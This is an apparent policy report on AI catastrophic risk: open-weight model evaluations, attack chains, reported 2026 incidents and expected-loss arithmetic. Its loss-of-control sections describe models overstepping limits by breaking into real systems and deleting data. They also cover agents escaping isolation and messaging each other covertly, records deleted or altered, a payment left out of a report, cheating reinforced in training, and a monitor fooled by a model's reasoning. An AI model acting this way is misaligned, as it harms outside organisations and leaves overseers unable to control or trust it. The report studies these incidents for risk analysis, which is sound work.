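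This version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, at hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. In biology, this version did about as well as o3 in a set of outside tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored as well as the ordinary gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

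OpenAI also had a fixed limit, which it calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this limit if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that even the altered version fell short of the limit in both fields.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the comparison with rivals, if anything, made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not alter the other open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They also caution that differences of a few points may be noise, and that someone with better training data might make gpt-oss more capable than they did. The result is still good evidence about gpt-oss, but it does not show that the much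 stronger open-weight models of 2026 are safe.

The independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Uren summarises, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released only about six weeks to two months before it. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who could already misuse Opus 4.5 easily would have gained little from Kimi beyond privacy and perhaps a lower price, while someone whom Anthropic kept banning would have gained a model that was nearly as good at many tasks. The marginal risk therefore depends on the access people already have to closed models, as well as on the test scores.

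Irregular's comparison of Kimi K3 with an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, is closer to what NTIA had in mind. Over long sessions, Kimi K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before Kimi K3's launch.

Any comparison made at release can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues warn that users may train the model further, and that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the original results less reliable. They recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a retest.

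### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method could miss danger that builds up gradually. If developers compare each release only with the models already available, a series of releases could make open-weight models dangerous without any single release standing out.

This can happen quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks a year, each new release raises the number by 5 percent, and a regulator objects only if a release adds more than 10 percent to the current total. The first release brings the total to 1,050 and the second to about 1,103. After ten releases there are about 1,629 attacks a year, 63 percent more than at the start, and the regulator has never had a reason to object. If the regulator had compared every release with the original 1,000, it would have had a reason to object at the second.

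Ten releases can happen quickly. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out as open weights between June and November 2026. After each release, the next developer could cite a stronger model as proof that the danger already existed.

A fixed starting point also has a drawback. Blocking the tenth release would prevent only about 78 attacks a year, because the other 551 extra attacks come from models people already have. Comparing the tenth release with the ninth correctly shows what blocking it would achieve. The comparison with the original 1,000 is more useful for deciding whether developers should keep publishing stronger models at all, a decision that is better made early, while most of the increase can still be avoided.

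Tse and colleagues would base the amount of scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models, and reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass them. That standard also moves as closed models improve, so an open-weight model that stayed six months behind would never qualify for the most intensive testing, however capable both kinds of model became. A limit based on what a model can help someone do, like OpenAI's High capability threshold, doesn't shift this way.

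Gradual growth might give people time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but act forcefully after a small one. AI would presumably make biological attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a minor attack would prompt a ban before a major one became possible. The essay grants that there might be no minor attack first, because such attacks are very rare and AI is improving fast. But it argues that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

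Hacking may be a poor warning sign, though, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. People might blame a steep rise in break-ins on slow patching or careless closed-model companies. A ban would stop new releases but wouldn't remove the copies people already had. If the ban took a year to pass and open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, those copies would by then be more capable than the best closed models were at the time of the warning.

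## How could advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and what is the evidence?

No known attack or accident involving an AI model has killed large numbers of people. Arguments that one might are based on chains of events, some of which have already happened and some of which are inferred. Three chains get most of the attention: people using AI to attack infrastructure, people using it to make a biological weapon, and an AI system escaping its operators' control.

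### An attack on infrastructure

To cause a catastrophe by hacking, a group would have to turn an ordinary break-in into a prolonged failure of something people need to stay alive, such as electricity, clean water or hospital care.

| Step | Evidence that AI has helped with it |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model that is good at hacking | Observed many times |
| Break into organisations that run essential services | Observed, for example in the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude |
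| Reach the equipment that keeps the service running | Attempted at a Mexican water utility, with no sign of success |
| Shut down many sites at once | Inferred |
| Keep them shut long enough for people to die | Inferred |

Hackers have cut off electricity without AI, so the later steps are possible. It is less clear whether AI would make them much easier, but the case that it would has become stronger during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in July.

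Those simulations imitated office networks. Industrial equipment differs from site to site, and operators can often run it by hand, so a group that got into 50 utilities might still be unable to shut most of them down. The most skilled attackers also have reasons to hold back. Extortionists want victims who can pay, and a government that causes mass deaths risks retaliation. A group that wanted destruction for its own sake would not have these reasons, and such groups gain the most from a model that can replace scarce experts.

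Most defences against this chain do not involve AI. Operators can separate control equipment from office networks, keep working backups and practise running the service manually. These measures work whichever AI model the attacker uses.

### Help with a biological weapon

A biological attack would require someone who wants to carry it out, expert guidance, materials and equipment, enough practical skill to make the weapon work, and a release that outpaces the public health response. AI's most visible effect has been on expert guidance. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several major developers added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those results don't show that novices can now succeed.

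The main uncertainty is how much AI helps with the practical steps of making such weapons. Inside Privacy's summary of the same report says there is substantial doubt about how much AI raises the real-world risk, because producing these weapons is difficult in ways that information alone doesn't solve. Better evidence is hard to obtain. ASIS International explains that researchers who study how AI could help people make weapons, or who publish their results, might break national security laws or international treaties, and that governments often classify the relevant data.

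An example with invented numbers shows why the practical steps matter so much. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, with a 50 percent chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance to 70 percent at every step, the overall chance rises to about 17 percent, more than five times as high. If AI helps that much with only two of the steps, the overall chance rises to just 6 percent. A model's ability to answer biology questions as well as an expert is therefore weak evidence about the overall danger until someone also measures how much the model helps in the laboratory.

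The specialised AI tools that scientists use, for example to design proteins, are also a concern. Bengio and colleagues report that 23 percent of the best-performing ones have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools has high potential for misuse and is fully open source. In a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards.

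Filters on closed models can have gaps that nobody notices. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that one of its filters had had a gap for 11 months, and it belatedly raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Outside the AI industry, suppliers can check who is ordering dangerous materials, and health authorities can detect an outbreak early and treat the people affected. The absence of an AI-assisted attack so far is only mildly reassuring, since biological attacks were very rare before AI too.

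### Loss of control

A loss of control could start with misalignment, a tendency in a model to act against what its developers and users want. From there the chain might run as follows:

1. The model acts against its operators' wishes.
2. It gets access to systems that they didn't authorise.
3. They don't notice in time, perhaps because it conceals what it is doing.
4. They try to stop it and fail.
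5. It does damage on a national or global scale.

In 2026, AI models acted against their operators' wishes, got into real companies' computers and went unnoticed for days or months. Outside laboratory experiments, no public report describes a model defeating a developer's attempt to shut it down or causing damage approaching national scale by itself.

### Claude's four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins that the company found when it searched its records in July. Anthropic added a fourth in September, along with a much longer assessment. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computers and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercise connected. Anthropic had switched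 off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

| Model | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, where 15 systems installed it, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
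| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

In July Anthropic had mostly blamed the faulty set-up. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation, and the company now thinks it was wrong to take this at face value. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the original record and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

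Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that Claude had hidden its actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. But its checks before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

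When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the break-ins. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. But an AI monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing real was at stake.

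Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a fifth case, from tests of the same model by the British government's AISI. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A faulty connection can't explain this, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the exercise.

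### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known incident began in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got past the controls that separated them from the internet during the company's hacking tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The models ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained limited private data and some login details, although OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or products.

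The agents broke in to look for answers to a test, but gained nothing from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but kept going because they had read online about a stricter marking scheme that OpenAI wasn't using.

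OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work and share their findings. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that some models also deleted or altered records of their actions. That is an important difference from Anthropic's four cases, because developers depend on such records to discover what went wrong.

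OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. A team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp their significance. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems around July 11, and OpenAI's first useful alert came on July 19. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

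OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models could cause a loss of control. It isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in if it had been switched on for these tests. ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

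A hundredfold reduction is large, but the number of attacks that remain also depends on how often people run the models. If 30 percent of unprotected runs led to an attack, 0.3 percent of protected runs still would, or 3,000 in every million, and other safeguards would have to catch those.

### Meta, Google and a growing list

In August 2026 Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error like Anthropic's, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular, the security company involved in the testing, said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and the model hadn't escaped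 from a sealed environment. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected.

OpenAI has since disclosed many smaller cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company's public list contained 19 by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused it access. In another, a model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet held only test currency, which normally has no market value, but Kovacs (2026) notes in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that the model left the payment out of its report. An omission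 like that would matter a great deal if the money were real.

Most of these cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. OpenAI had known about another episode but not announced it. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German website for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that no American law requires companies to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act may. The number of known cases therefore depends on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes, and a developer that has reported none may not have searched. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records, so its count of four is probably more complete than most.

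The known harm from all these incidents is exposed data, deleted records, compromised servers and the work of cleaning up. Criminals using AI cause far more human and financial harm every year. The incidents are evidence of how models behave when a task is hard and supervision is weak, and they are documented examples of the early steps towards loss of control. They provide no direct evidence that a model could withstand a determined effort to stop it.

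### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers publish their own estimates of catastrophic risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends this rating partly by arguing that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

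METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

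Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A low estimate of catastrophic risk is less reassuring if it depends on what models can't yet do rather than on their being safe, because the next release could make it outdated. Developers should use the time before then to fix the models' safety problems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released more capable models since July, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has solved a simulated network that earlier models couldn't.

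METR found a similar problem with automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. Faster research matters for loss of control because it could leave less time to find and fix misalignment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that METR saw a great deal of internal evidence but that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

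Even full access might not settle whether more powerful AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control, because researchers have no agreed way to test for this (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that models' ability to recognise tests is another obstacle.

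### Three years, or several decades?

Without a reliable measure, experts disagree widely. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

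OpenAI's investigation supports the first part of that argument. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model, and the training then reinforced them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that if an automated grader fails to detect a cheat, the model still gets the points and becomes more likely to cheat next time. The step from cheating on tests to taking over is much larger, and no incident so far has shown it.

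Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects progress to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040.

Christiano was estimating the danger of a takeover, and Erdil the speed of progress, so someone could accept Erdil's 20 percent and still be alarmed. If a takeover before 2029 required such an AI, and the arrival of one had a 50 percent chance of leading to a takeover by then, the overall chance of a takeover before 2029 would be 10 percent. The 50 percent is invented for illustration, and the dispute about alignment is over what the real figure is. Someone who thought that developers would almost certainly keep control might put it at 1 percent, which would lower the overall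 chance to 0.2 percent.

Longer timelines would give developers more chances to correct mistakes and governments more time to learn from small incidents, but wouldn't necessarily lower the eventual risk.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor also led the study that proposed the six-step test of marginal risk. They think AI is important, and compare it with electricity and the internet. But they argue that it will take decades to change the world, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

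Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophe depends on a distinction between ability and power. However capable a model is, it can do only as much damage as its access allows, and people decide how much access to give it. A hospital or an electricity company would want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. A system that misunderstood or ignored its instructions would fail early, when the stakes were still low. Operators can also limit damage with familiar methods, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, and switches that cut off a system when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deceptive models as an engineering problem that developers can look for and correct.

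The OpenAI incident fits part of this picture well. An existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm, but nobody had turned it on for those tests. Organisational failures of this kind cause accidents in aviation and chemical plants. OpenAI's remedies were also conventional: better isolation, faster alerts and clearer rules about who can stop a test.

But the incident weakens the argument that people will hand over power gradually. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access, and they did so during a test, when the stakes should have been low and developers should have been discovering such problems. A model's access depends on what it can break into as well as what people grant it, so the distinction between ability and power protects us less as models get better at hacking.

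Slow adoption may also offer less protection than it appears to. A cautious hospital might wait ten years before letting AI make medical decisions, but AI companies already run their newest models on their own systems before any customer has tested them. An accident could begin inside one of those companies even if other organizations adopt AI slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI stopped it. They could add that a takeover would require a model to keep its access while people actively tried to remove it, which nobody has observed outside experiments. Their argument that the later steps would be hard is still reasonable. But they expected ordinary caution to prevent the earlier steps, and its failure to do so in this case weakens their argument.

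They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. Resilience still requires operators to control their models properly. OpenAI could isolate its model in July because it had the only copies. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The people who run those models will decide for themselves whether to monitor them.

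## How can steady losses be weighed against a rare catastrophe?

Insurers compare frequent small losses with rare large ones by calculating the expected loss, which is the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. If a factory has a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that would cost $1 billion, its expected loss from fire is $10 million a year. A chain of shops that loses $10 million to thieves every year has the same expected loss. In any given year the factory will lose either nothing or $1 billion, but the expected loss helps its owner decide how much to spend on sprinklers.

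People who argue about AI use the word "risk" in different ways. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common meanings: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an AI takeover is "a major risk" if one is thinking of how bad it would be and the other of how unlikely it is.

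### How likely would a catastrophe have to be?

Experts disagree too widely about AI catastrophes to supply a reliable probability. But for a catastrophe of a given size, we can still calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely the catastrophe would have to be for its expected loss to equal what criminals already take.

The size of a rare catastrophe is often taken from a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They modelled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. Across three versions of the attack, the world economy would lose an average of $3.5 trillion of output over five years.

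The FBI linked $893 million of losses to AI in 2025. An attack that caused $3.5 trillion in losses would have the same expected annual loss if its chance of happening in any given year were about 0.026 percent, or about once in 3,900 years. For all the online crime in the FBI's report, which caused $20.877 billion in losses, the break-even probability is about 0.6 percent a year, or once in roughly 170 years. The calculation uses the full $3.5 trillion rather than a fifth of it because a single attack in one year would cause the whole loss, however long the damage took to appear.

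Lloyd's also published probabilities: 3.32 percent for the mildest version, 0.50 percent for a severe one and 0.12 percent for the worst, which would cost $16 trillion. The total is about 3.9 percent. Lloyd's says these probabilities cover the next five years, but it also describes the three versions as one-in-30-year, one-in-200-year and one-in-1,000-year events, which would make the probabilities annual. If they are annual, the expected loss is about $140 billion a year, nearly seven times the FBI's total for all online crime. If they cover five years, it is about $28 billion a year, a third more than the FBI's total.

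These estimates have little evidence behind them. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's concedes that there are few precedents and that payments companies mostly run their own software, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged nobody has ever seen attacks like these. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) finds it hard to give such extreme predictions much credibility when so little data supports them.

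Other researchers estimate much smaller losses. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a study that ran six extreme scenarios through the same economic model, which traces how lost output in one industry reduces output in others. The costliest was an attack on American hospitals, at up to $62 billion. Lloyd's expects the payments attack to cost the United States alone $1.1 trillion, about 18 times as much. The scenarios differ, so this doesn't prove Lloyd's wrong, but even a coordinated attack on several critical industries at once cost no more than $47 billion in the study Eling describes.

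In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) started from insurance claims instead of a scenario. They found more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each hit several organisations at once, measured how quickly such events become rarer as they get bigger, and extended the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. They expect a loss of about $200 billion or more once every 206 years on average. This estimate is only a rough guide, because its standard deviation is 621 years.

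The table shows how much the break-even probability depends on the catastrophe someone has in mind.

| Size of the loss | Example | Annual probability that matches AI-linked losses | Annual probability that matches all reported online crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 billion | Attack on American hospitals, highest estimate | 1.4% | 34% |
| $200 billion | About 100 times the largest event in the insurance claims | 0.45% | 10% |
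| $3.5 trillion | Payments attack, average version | 0.026% | 0.6% |
| $16 trillion | Payments attack, worst version | 0.006% | 0.13% |

An event expected once in 206 years has about a 0.49 percent chance of happening in any given year, just above the 0.45 percent in the table. On Henderson and colleagues' figures, losses of $200 billion or more have an expected cost at least as large as that of all the AI-linked crime in the FBI's report, but probably much smaller than that of online crime as a whole. On Lloyd's figures, the catastrophe has a higher expected cost than either. Someone who dismisses catastrophe because AI-linked crime already costs $893 million a year has to believe that an event like the payments attack is very unlikely.

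### What is wrong with the sum

The crime figures come from reports to an American agency, while the $3.5 trillion Lloyd's loss is a worldwide total. Using only the American share of that loss raises the break-even probabilities about threefold, to 0.08 percent for AI-linked crime and 1.9 percent for all online crime. Counting unreported crime would raise them further.

The two amounts also measure different things. The FBI counts money that victims lost, much of which criminals now have, while Lloyd's counts production that would be lost. Economists would normally treat the two differently, although the distinction may not matter to someone who has lost their savings.

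Neither amount includes deaths. Suppose a disease killed a million people and a government valued preventing each death at $10 million. The deaths would add $10 trillion, nearly three times the loss in the payments attack. Leaving deaths out of a comparison in dollars in effect values each life at zero, though many people dislike putting any price on lives.

Lloyd's didn't assume that AI would cause its hypothetical payments attack, so comparing the full $3.5 trillion loss with AI-linked crime overstates AI's part in the attack. It is fairer to compare the crime losses AI adds with the expected losses it adds by making the attack more likely. If AI raised the annual chance of the attack from 0.5 percent to 0.526 percent, the expected annual loss would rise by about $893 million, the total the FBI linked to AI. No one could detect such a small change in probability. The FBI's total also overstates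 AI's part, since scammers would have stolen some of that money without AI.

Two risks with the same expected loss may not be equally bad. A large economy can absorb $893 million spread over many victims, although some victims can't absorb their own losses. Losing trillions at once could bankrupt sound companies and leave governments without the money to help. People pay insurers more than their expected losses for much the same reason.

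The most important problem for policy is that the sum compares total harm, whereas a government needs to know how much harm a measure would prevent. If new checks at banks stopped a tenth of AI-linked losses, they would save about $89 million a year. A programme that cut the annual chance of the payments attack from 0.5 to 0.49 percent would save an expected $350 million a year, but only $35 million if it cut the chance to 0.499 percent. Banks could find out within a year or two whether their checks worked, but the managers of the payments programme might never know how much they had reduced the risk.

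### NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover

Cyberattacks caused very large losses before AI could do much hacking. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. It cost the drug company Merck about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. Fortune (2018) reported that the White House blamed Russia and called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history".

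The usual estimate of the total damage, $10 billion, also comes from the White House. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible figure available but attributes its popularity partly to repetition in the media. Johansmeyer collected estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. By these estimates, nine others cost at least as much as NotPetya. But the data are poor. Ten of the 24 events had only one estimate, or several identical ones that may have had the same origin.

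In late August 2025 an attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems. Its main British factories stopped for about five weeks, costing the company's British manufacturing roughly £108 million a week. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of cyberattacks in Britain, estimated the total British loss at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). The attack left more than 5,000 organisations worse off, although the attackers had broken into only one. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff because they had no orders to fill.

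The Centre based this estimate on a model and on what it knew by mid-October. It assumed that full production would return in early January 2026 and left out losses abroad.

*Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) puts the loss from the attack at about $2.5 billion. That is nearly three times the AI-linked losses the FBI recorded in all of 2025, and well above the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. However, most of the loss was lost production, which California's law may not count, and the law covers only harm to which a frontier model materially contributed.

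Neither attack depended on advanced AI. NotPetya came years before the first capable chatbots, and the Jaguar Land Rover attack happened more than seven months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers without advanced AI can therefore already cause disasters that meet the $1 billion threshold. AI could make such disasters more frequent without making each one larger.

A billion-dollar cyberattack is small compared with the worst natural disasters. Johansmeyer told War on the Rocks that four recent cyber events, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, cost $8 billion to $10 billion in total. Hurricane Katrina cost around $125 billion.

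### Why past averages say little about the worst case

Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, which means that a single extreme case can greatly change the average. Wealth is also heavy-tailed. If a billionaire replaced one person in a room of 100 adults, the average wealth would rise far above what anyone else in the room has. Height clusters around its average, so replacing one person with the tallest person in the world would barely change the room's average height.

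In the insurance claims that Henderson and colleagues studied, an event ten times as large was only about 5.5 times as rare. Suppose 100 events in a decade cost at least $10 million each. At that ratio, about 18 of them would cost at least $100 million, and about three at least $1 billion. The expected number above $10 billion would be 0.6, and above $100 billion about 0.11. Most decades would pass without a $100 billion event, and anyone who averaged the losses from such a decade would conclude that the danger was modest.

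But events that cause ten times the loss are only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the step below it. The largest events therefore contribute the most to the expected loss, although they hardly ever appear in the records. If the pattern continued forever, the expected loss would be infinite. The pattern must stop somewhere because the world has only so much to lose, but the average depends on where it stops, so nobody can calculate a reliable average without already knowing the worst case.

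Mathematicians express the pattern as a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and if α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The 5.5 in the insurance claims corresponds to an α of about 0.74. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites values between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimates values below 0.5 for some kinds of incident. In the 2021 study's 110 cases of extortion, the average loss was about 63 times the median.

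Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, had already found an α of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. With that value, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7 rather than two, because a longer period is more likely to include a very large breach.

The pattern can also change. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that α for data breaches fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. At the middle of each range, a breach 100 times as large was about 20 times as rare in the earlier period and about five times as rare in the later one. An insurer who relied on the older data would have badly underestimated the risk of large breaches after 2015. Insurers who rely on today's figures could make the same mistake if AI lets attackers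 hit many more victims at once.

The largest losses may be rarer than a pure power law implies. Henderson and colleagues found that two other distributions, both with fewer giant events, fitted their claims data about as well. People also react during a disaster, as when companies that NotPetya hadn't yet reached switched off their computers. And the loss per person tends to fall as breaches get larger, so the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of people affected.

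One event can dominate a whole record, as breach data for 2026 show. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that a count of American breaches in the first half of the year included 343 million exposures of someone's data. Nearly 80 percent came from a single attack on Canvas, an education platform. But the attackers themselves supplied the Canvas figure of 275 million, and public filings confirmed only about 18,400 people. The half-year total is either 343 million or about 68 million, depending on which Canvas figure is right.

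None of these studies helps much in estimating the risk of biological attacks or loss of control over AI. Breach records describe what criminals and governments have done with computers. Even with a perfect record of that behaviour, we couldn't tell how often someone with different aims, or an AI system that nobody could stop, might cause mass deaths.

### Other reasons to put one risk first

The size of the expected loss isn't the only reason to deal with one risk before another.

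Fraud losses are better evidenced, since victims can show their bank statements, whereas the payments attack exists only in a model. But weak evidence doesn't make a risk small. Suppose an official thinks the annual probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 270, much higher than the middle estimate. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason for more caution, and for spending money early on better evidence, which usually costs little compared with either kind of harm.

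Some losses are reversible. Jaguar Land Rover resumed limited production in October, and Lloyd's expects that the world economy would recover fully by the third year from even the payments attack in its scenario. A disease that killed a million people would do permanent harm even if it cost the economy less. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, argue mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that detecting an irreversible harm can't substitute for preventing it. Their result assumes that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action, so it wouldn't apply to a monitor that reliably blocks it in time.

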